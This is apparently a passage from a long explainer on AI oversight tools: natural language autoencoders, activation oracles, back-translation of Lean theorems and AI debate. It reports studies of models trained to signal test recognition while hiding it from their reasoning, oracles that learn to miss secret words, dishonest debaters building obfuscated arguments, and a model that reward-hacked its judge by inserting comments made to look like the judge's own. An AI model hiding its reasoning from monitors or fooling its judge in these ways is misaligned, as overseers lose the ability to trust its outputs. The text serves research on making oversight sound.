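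Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They could then use the symbol as the correct answer when directly checking methods that read the activations before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes (simple formulas that compute a score from an activation), 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None beat chance consistently. The researchers did not test NLAs, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but NLAs have yet to pass a test of this kind.

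### True themes, invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input, a form of *confabulation*. For the carrot poem, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into single claims and compare each with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records gave the correct subject but named a chronicle the passage never mentions. Most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims repeated across the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

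Based on these patterns, the researchers advise readers to look for recurring themes, check factual details against the original text, and confirm any important conclusion by another method, as in the language-switching case. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and the claims that matter most to an auditor are about the model's reasoning, which no text can confirm.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. For the sentence "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", one description gave three different real names, all wrong. The percentages may overstate the problem, because a correct claim about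 what the model expected next could also count as unsupported.

The same descriptions were still informative. A language model that read only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Most of the wrong options would not fit the text's theme, so a description can be useful for this task even if nearly all its details are wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used false alternatives that were much closer to the true account. A language model wrote a short, true account of part of a conversation and then up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. For instance, a conversation about "reality-shifting" might become one about "time-traveling". Another language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description.

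Its score was the share of false versions that the true account beat, so guessing gives about 0.5. The accounts' wording alone can reveal which one is true, so Denamganaï also measured a baseline using a description from a different conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the baseline was 0.563. The right description closed only (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 12%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B, it closed about 25%. Reading the conversation itself closed 92% to nearly 100%. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the score with Qwen's descriptions rose to 0.857, so the descriptions identify the conversation's subject.

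One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for true claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking the claims. Rewarding true claims throughout training made false claims rarer, mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA rewarded for true claims wrote "likely university setting". Rewarding true claims only in a short final phase worked better. It made the checkable claims substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

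### The activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge?

A plausible description doesn't have to come from the activation, because the verbalizer is a capable language model that can pick up the topic and fill in the rest from what it already knows. Lek and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) showing that descriptions can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge. A related worry is *text inversion*, where the verbalizer reconstructs the words near the activation and then comments on those, as anyone with the transcript could.

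*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares NLA descriptions to people's reports about their own minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating such reports as evidence of what people *believe* about their mental states. By analogy, an NLA's description is evidence of how the verbalizer interprets an activation, which may differ from what the activation does in the network.

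Several experiments show that verbalizers use the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives an oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that only reconstructed the words would answer the same way each time. The paper's improved oracles did noticeably better on this test than earlier ones.

The cleanest evidence comes from models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it, so reconstructing the text can't reveal the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve such models. The verbalizers, which write the descriptions, had trained only on the original models without the secrets, but they still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

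In the hidden-motive audit, the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on documents about the reward models' biases. The NLA's own training data did not mention the biases. When a description named them, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory of those documents. This uncertainty hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, but it does matter if the description is supposed to show what the model was computing at that moment.

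Even a verbalizer that reads activations may miss the information an auditor needs. Denamganaï also put hints into multiple-choice questions and reran the model without them to find out whether the hint had caused its answer, which the transcript alone doesn't show. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a language model reading them recovered little of the information.

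Bazzani and Mossing report a similar failure on a different hint task, where neither longer training nor their improvements helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model *would* have done. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, in the two models studied, this information was present but was lost when the activations were put into words.

### Confidence and blind spots

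An auditor could tolerate many wrong answers if the verbalizer signalled which ones to trust. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with the guessing game, using 20 secret words, four activation oracles and 6,000 questions per oracle and method. They compared several ways of measuring confidence, including these three:

- *Stated confidence.* The oracle rates its own answer from 0 to 100.
- *Agreement.* The oracle answers the same question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer is the confidence.
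- *Forced choice.* The software computes how likely the oracle is to give each of the 20 possible words and picks the likeliest.

The last three columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Stated confidence | Agreement | Forced choice |
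|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

Stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B rated almost every answer 100, although only 22% were right. Agreement worked much better. In one example from the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, a correct and an incorrect answer both had a stated confidence of 100%, but agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

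Forced choice was better still and raised accuracy, because most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Torrielli and colleagues conclude that the oracles have more information than their written answers contain. But forced choice requires a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have one. Agreement can still help the auditor decide which answers to investigate first.

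None of these measures helps if the verbalizer has learned not to mention something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word. In the clearest condition, oracles trained on a model with the same secret word as the one being read named that word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. The differences were smaller for models that also refused direct questions about the secret, but training on the same word still gave no reliable advantage.

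A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the answer. The oracle often remained confident when it gave a different word, so an auditor would see no sign that anything was missing.

The blind spot was also specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and those trained on a "moon" model did the opposite.

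## If the original can be recovered from the words, are the words true?

You can check a translation by having someone translate it back without seeing the original, then comparing the result with the original. Researchers use this *round-trip check* on two of the restatements discussed so far. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into words and the words back into an activation. In formal mathematics, a language model turns a Lean statement back into English for comparison with the original theorem.

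### The argument for reconstruction

An NLA's reconstructor receives only the description. If it recovers the activation much more accurately than guessing the average activation would, the description must contain information about that activation.

Training won't necessarily remove false claims, because a false claim can still carry information that helps to rebuild the activation. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever a text is about Latin American textiles, and never otherwise. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase indicates Latin American textiles, so the phrase helps it as much as a true one would.

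### An NLA trained on falsehoods

Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment that tested whether training removes such claims. The experimenters used Anthropic's published code to train two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The NLAs differed only in the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start. One learned from Claude's usual best guesses, and the other from false descriptions that were related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras originated in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

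After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was true of the text. The experimenters called the claims it judged true "plausible", because nobody knows what is true of the model's computation.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
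| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told which NLA had learned from falsehoods. Training after the warm start also made the normal NLA less truthful.

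Two control experiments show what training does remove. In one, Claude ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer copied this sentence at first but stopped within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. In the other, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in its descriptions through metaphors such as "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". By the end of training, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

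The descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them. Training therefore removes text that doesn't vary with the activation, but it can keep a false claim that does.

The false descriptions also contained some truth. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and those last words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns those words, reached 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the score, with the false claims around them lowering it only slightly. The experimenters could not tell how much the false claims contributed.

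The experiment covered one small, fairly old model and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own run. Larger NLAs are more truthful. With the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were plausible. But that NLA explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small ones, so reconstruction scores are also a poor guide to which NLA is more truthful.

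### What the reconstruction loss cannot reward

Lek and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the claims from each of four released NLAs were unsupported. Their judge skipped predictions about upcoming text, so correct predictions should not have inflated these rates. When they retrained NLAs on three open models, an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Both quantities change during training, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs.

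The descriptions also became more informative during training. A language model reading them got better at telling apart closely related texts, which might differ as little as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" do.

Lek and colleagues derive a formula that shows what the standard loss can and cannot reward. The software first rescales every activation *h* and every reconstruction *u* to length 1. The rest takes three steps:

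1. The squared distance between them is ‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2h·u = 2 − 2h·u.
2. Many activations can receive the same description. If their average is μ, the average loss for that description is 2 − 2μ·u.
3. The reconstructor does best by pointing *u* in the same direction as μ, which makes μ·u equal to the length of μ. The best possible loss is therefore 2 − 2‖μ‖.

The loss depends only on the average of the activations that share a description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Without a description, their average is (0, 0) and the best loss is 2. The description "horizontal" is true of right and left, and useful because it rules out up and down. But right and left also average to (0, 0), so the best loss is still 2.

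The description "right or up" also rules out two of the four possibilities, but unlike the other description, it lowers the best loss. The average of right and up is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, so the best loss falls to about 0.59.

The words don't appear in the formula either. If the verbalizer wrote "vertical" for right and left, and "horizontal" for up and down, every loss would stay the same.

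### Rewarding more of the information

In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is "right", but noise has moved it to a point almost as close to "up". The description "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". The reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels. In the four-direction example, the reward for "horizontal" is almost exactly one bit, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

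The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own runs of the standard method. The last two columns show how often a language model could answer questions about the source text from the description alone.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, standard | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
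| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points with almost no change in the correct answers, and writing defects fell by more than a third. But most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, which Lek and colleagues acknowledge can include false wording.

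### Identifying an activation and describing it

Even a perfect reconstruction would not settle whether the whole description is true. Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes *identifying* an activation, which means picking it out from others, from *characterising* it, which means saying what it does in the network. In their example, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model has decided to make bad news sound gentler. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged.

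An intervention can test that second part. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement would not have had this effect if the Texas feature had played no part in the answer. A reconstruction score doesn't test a comparable prediction about what the model will do.

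The best evidence against this argument comes from an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing a true claim did more damage than removing a false one, so the score partly reflects truth. Removing a false claim also did more damage if the claim was related to the text.

Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the text would produce the same ranking, since true claims are closest to it and unrelated false claims are furthest away. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it. This second point matters more, because auditors care most about claims about the model's reasoning, and the experiment provides no evidence on those. It does show some connection between truth and reconstruction for claims about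 the text, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

Deleting a claim also removes its topic, which may be what the reconstructor was using. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) kept the topic and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. In descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, this noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the general subject rather than the specific facts.

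Šekrst and Geld suggest a better test that uses the reconstructor. An auditor edits the claim in question and reconstructs the activation from both versions. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned "rabbit" into "mouse" this way. The test takes more work than reading a score, but it can prove a claim wrong.

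### Private codes, and when a round trip is good evidence

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they can come to use words in ways that nobody else does. Denamganaï proves that reconstruction scores cannot detect this, so even a high score doesn't guarantee what a human reader will learn. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "reward" and "penalty" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the original. Every reconstruction and score stays the same, but a human reader now learns the opposite of the truth.

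Dingeto observed such codes in small artificial systems. A program generated the texts by filling in templates, so the correct description of each activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the pair came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the original reconstruction depended on the wording 53% to 89% of the time, compared with 8% to 23% for the new one. The new reconstructor still used the true claims, so it was not simply worse at reading.

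Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in the large NLAs that researchers have tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes hidden in the exact phrasing, but not evidence that the descriptions are true, because a false claim stays false when it is paraphrased or translated. Denamganaï tried a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was no worse than the original at picking out the true account of a conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did work better with its partner's descriptions in some tests.

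A round trip is good evidence that a restatement is faithful only when the return translator reads the words in their ordinary meaning and was not trained with the writer. Otherwise, the round trip may succeed only because the two share a private code. The return translator must also work without seeing the original, and the comparison must be fine enough to detect the details that matter. Replacing an NLA's reconstructor with an independent one addresses the problem of private codes, but it doesn't fix a distance measure that hardly changes when a description gives the wrong name.

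Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the artificial systems, new verbalizers then stated these facts correctly and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, verbalizers stated them correctly about 45% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. The remedy works only for facts chosen in advance.

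### Translating Lean back into English

*Back-translation* comes closer to meeting these conditions. One model translates the English theorem into Lean. A second model, which has not seen the English, translates the Lean statement back into English, and a judge compares the two English texts. The second model is usually a general-purpose language model that was not trained together with the first to pass this check. Its task is also easier, since language models translate formal statements into English far more accurately than the reverse, as Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *AIPROVER*.

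*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) provides a useful test case, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A closed interval is a typical compact set.) It gives three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements:

- *Version A* says that if the set K is compact and not empty, some point x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- *Version B* is the same but doesn't require K to be non-empty.
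- *Version C* says that for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x).

Version C is trivial, because x can be y itself, so proving it doesn't reveal the mistake. Back-translation should, because "for each point, some point has a value at least as high" doesn't mean that a single point has the highest value of all.

Version B is harder to catch by back-translation. It is false because the empty set is compact but contains no point at which a function could attain a maximum. But a good back-translation would be "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which matches the original exactly. The English theorem also omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which mathematicians take for granted. Failed attempts to prove Version B should still expose the mistake.

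Version A, the faithful one, could even fail. Its back-translation mentions a non-empty set, so it covers slightly less than the English does when read literally. The judge in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has to decide whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. The first implication matters more, because a proof of a weaker statement doesn't prove the theorem. A judge that applied this test without allowing for convention would reject Version A and accept Version B.

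The most dangerous error is one that both translators make. Karazoupis's misstatement of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean includes the equation (p + q) − n = 0, and subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. A back-translator that overlooks this rule would write "p plus q minus n equals zero". A reader would take that to mean p + q = n, and the misstatement would pass both this check and Lean's. Two different models can both overlook the rule if they learned from ordinary mathematics.

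### How well back-translation works

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *claimcheck*. They collected 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement written in a proof assistant (Lean, Isabelle or Rocq) or in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs. In one Dafny example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the formal version removed the last one. The back-translation read "all elements except the last one", and the judge spotted the difference.

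Many of the mismatches came from damaging a correct pair, so a judge could score well by noticing which statements looked edited, without understanding them. Amster and colleagues therefore also rewrote about a third of the statements in ways that kept their meaning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The table shows the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. The "list" describes harmless rewrites and common errors, and the judge also received it in both back-translation methods.

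| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of English and formal statement | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct comparison with the list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Back-translation only | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

When the back-translator could see the requirement, the judge caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful statements, probably because the back-translations repeated the requirement's content.

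For Lean, back-translation had the better average because it accepted many more of the faithful statements, about 87% compared with 71% for direct comparison with the list. But it caught fewer of the unfaithful ones, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Lean statements are unfaithful, and the errors resemble those in the benchmark. Back-translation would miss about 12 of them and wrongly reject roughly 110 faithful statements, while direct comparison would miss about 4 and wrongly reject roughly 270. Direct comparison is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong theorem. Another option is to use both and investigate any statement that either method rejects.

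The advantage also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, direct comparison with the list already scored 92% to 96%, and adding a back-translation alongside the formal statement changed the result by less than a point in every language. Back-translation may matter less as judges improve, although a person who can't read Lean will still need the English.

Jana and colleagues use back-translation as part of a stricter test. Two strong models each compare the English theorem with a back-translation of the Lean code, and compare the Lean code with a trusted version in another formal language where one exists. All four comparisons must succeed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 wrote code that compiled within four attempts for 92% of the 771 theorems, but only 42% had a complete proof and a statement that passed the test. Jana and colleagues don't report how often the test itself is wrong.

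Another variation, which Amster and colleagues describe for legal statutes, makes the last comparison exact. Their system translates the back-translation into logic again, and a solver decides whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This removes the judge's errors from the comparison, but it would still miss a misunderstanding that occurs in both formal versions.

None of these figures measures how often two translators make the same mistake. In Amster and colleagues' benchmark, most of the errors in the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq statements came from simple rules, such as negating a statement or changing a number. A model that misunderstands Lean makes different errors, and another model may well misunderstand the same things. An earlier test, which Amster and colleagues cite, used Lean statements that models had written and people had checked. Back-translation scored 0.65 on that test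 and direct comparison 0.85, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The test relied on DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, so current systems might do better, but the errors in its statements were closer to the ones that matter in practice.

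## What does a debate verdict establish, and what survives a summary of it?

Back-translation works only when someone has an original and can judge whether the result matches it. For some questions, such as whether a very long contract contains a harmful clause, no one has the time or skill to check the answer directly. Debate is a method for such cases. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them.

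In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and training rewards whichever model the judge prefers. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make telling the truth a model's best strategy.

### One number out of eight

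Irving and colleagues show how two debaters could settle how many primes are below a huge number by repeatedly halving the range in dispute. The same procedure works for a sum. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 adds to 31, but suppose a debater claims 32. The judge has time to add pairs of numbers and look up one entry, but not to add the whole list.

1. The debater has to give a total for each half of the list and says 9 and 23. The opponent challenges the 23, because 5 + 9 + 2 + 6 = 22.
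2. The debater splits 23 into 14 and 9. The opponent challenges the 9, because 2 + 6 = 8.
3. The debater splits 9 into 2 and 7, and the opponent challenges the 7.
4. The judge looks at the last number in the list. It is 6, so the debater loses.

A list of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits, and the judge would still look at one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that if debate can decide a question at all, the number of times the judge consults the transcript needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

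The debater said that the last number was 7, so the judge proves the debater's breakdown wrong by looking at the list. This also refutes the total of 32 if we assume that a debater with the right total would have split it correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a sum, but a debater who had the right total and split it carelessly would also lose.

The debate does not establish that the total is 31, because the judge never saw the other seven numbers. If the seventh number had been 8 instead of 2, the total would have been 37, but the debate could have gone the same way. An opponent who thought the total was 30 could also have won. "The judge verified that the total is 31" is therefore an unfaithful summary, even though the total is 31.

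A faithful summary would be: "The answer 32 lost because the debater said the last number was 7, and it is 6. The judge looked at no other number." Because the rules fix what the judge inspects, a program could fill in this summary from the record of the debate, as it can for a solver's verdict. It could not do so for a debate in free-flowing prose, which leaves no such record.

### When the opponent challenges the wrong part

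Now suppose the opponent challenges the 9 instead of the 23. The debater correctly splits 9 into 4 and 5. The opponent challenges the 5, and the debater correctly splits it into 4 and 1. The opponent then challenges the 1. The judge looks at the fourth number and finds a 1, so the debater wins with a false total.

This win establishes only that the fourth number is 1. An opponent who chose a half at random each time would find the false number in one debate out of eight, or about one in a million if the list had a million numbers. Winning is therefore evidence for an answer only if the opponent was able to find the flaw, and a reader can't tell whether that was so from "The answer survived a challenge."

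### Flaws that nobody can find

A competent opponent can find the false half of a sum by adding it up, but errors in other arguments can be harder to find. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters in which the dishonest side could often build an *obfuscated argument*, where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which. If the debater keeps splitting the ranges, nearly every range the opponent could pick contains no factor, so the judge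 will almost always find the dishonest debater's last statement true.

An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one to the judge, because it may also be long, with every inspected step correct and an opponent who insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could learn to distrust the argument about factors, since everyone knows that factoring is hard. But as far as they could tell, they could construct a harder-to-recognise obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

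A summary of a debate verdict can easily omit the condition that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. "The opponent found no error" may be accurate, but "the argument contains no error" follows only under that condition. To judge whether it holds, a reader needs to know how hard the search was, which the judge may not have known either.

### What the theorems promise

Later protocols try to deal with this problem, and each comes with its own guarantee and conditions:

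| Protocol | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | The best play leads to the right answer for any problem in a very large class | Both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and the judge follows a suitable algorithm |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | An honest debater with limited computing power can win against an opponent with unlimited power, using a fixed number of human judgements | The debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check |
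| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | After successful training, the answers are right with a probability close to 1, averaged over the questions | The AI can answer every part of the argument, and the conclusion does not depend on small changes in the parts' probabilities |

The "very large class" in the first row is PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy, because real models don't have unlimited computing power and people are not algorithms.

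Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power. If the right answer is yes, the honest debater convinces the judge with a probability above one half, whatever the opponent does. If the right answer is no, the judge says yes with a probability below one half. Repeating the debate makes both kinds of error rarer. They also used Lean to prove their main theorem for unreliable human judgements, which leaves little doubt about the theorem but doesn't show that a real model can write out its whole argument in steps that people could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

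*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that doesn't require the whole argument. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then chooses a part to examine further and earns points only for showing that the estimator's probability for that part is too high or too low.

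If one of an argument's ten parts is false and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false part either, so the part it picks is probably true and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

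This requires a condition called *stability*. Suppose someone claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so if each study has a probability ε of being wrong, the claim fails with probability at most 4ε. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong every time, because a different step could fail each time.

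The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. A prover can therefore lose even when the claim is true, so "the debate refuted the claim" would be an unfaithful summary. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a reader can't infer from it how reliable the verdict on one unusual question is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint defined the stability condition incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this, but a summary based on the earlier one would still give the wrong condition. Researchers are also studying alternatives to debate, such as the single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

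### Was there a debate at all?

"Verified by debate" can also describe how developers trained a model rather than how anyone checked a particular answer. In the 2018 proposal, a trained model can answer without a debate. In the 2023 protocol, the models still debate, but no person judges the debate, and users trust the answer unless the second model objects.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person using an AI system usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers use consultancy as the baseline that debate should outperform, so a reader who mistakes a consultancy for a debate will trust the answer too much.

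### How often judges are right

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

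Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%, so a summary can fairly say that debate helped people correct their judgments. But a coin toss would be right half the time, so a judge's choice after a debate is weak evidence for the chosen answer. Across debates and group discussions combined, the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. A summary that gives the judge's choice should therefore also give the judge's confidence.

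The results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be due to chance, and both models are now old.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them prompted to hold false beliefs. When the rules required the panel to agree, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Unanimity adds little support to a verdict if the judges had to agree.

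A judge's verdict can also cover less than readers assume. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge received only the solution in one version and both the solution and a critique in the other. Training rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

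Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). But in both versions, the judge was asked to decide whether the *final answer* was correct. A solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer should win, so "the judge approved the solution" overstates what the verdict establishes.

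### Quotations that a program has checked

Some debate experiments mark which parts of the transcript a program has checked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. When a debater quoted a story, a program searched the story for the exact words and labelled the quotation "verified" if it found them and "unverified" if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

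| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These figures are dated, since the main debater was GPT-4 Turbo. They also come from a setting that suits debate, because the debaters had information the judge lacked and could prove what the story said.

The label covers only the words of the quotation. A lying character's line would pass the check, and so would a sentence irrelevant to the question. The debater's explanation of what the quotation shows is still unchecked. If a summary combines a verified quotation and the debater's interpretation in one sentence, such as "the story shows that the captain knew about the leak", the reader can't tell which part the program checked. A summary that keeps the quotation, its label and the interpretation separate would avoid this.

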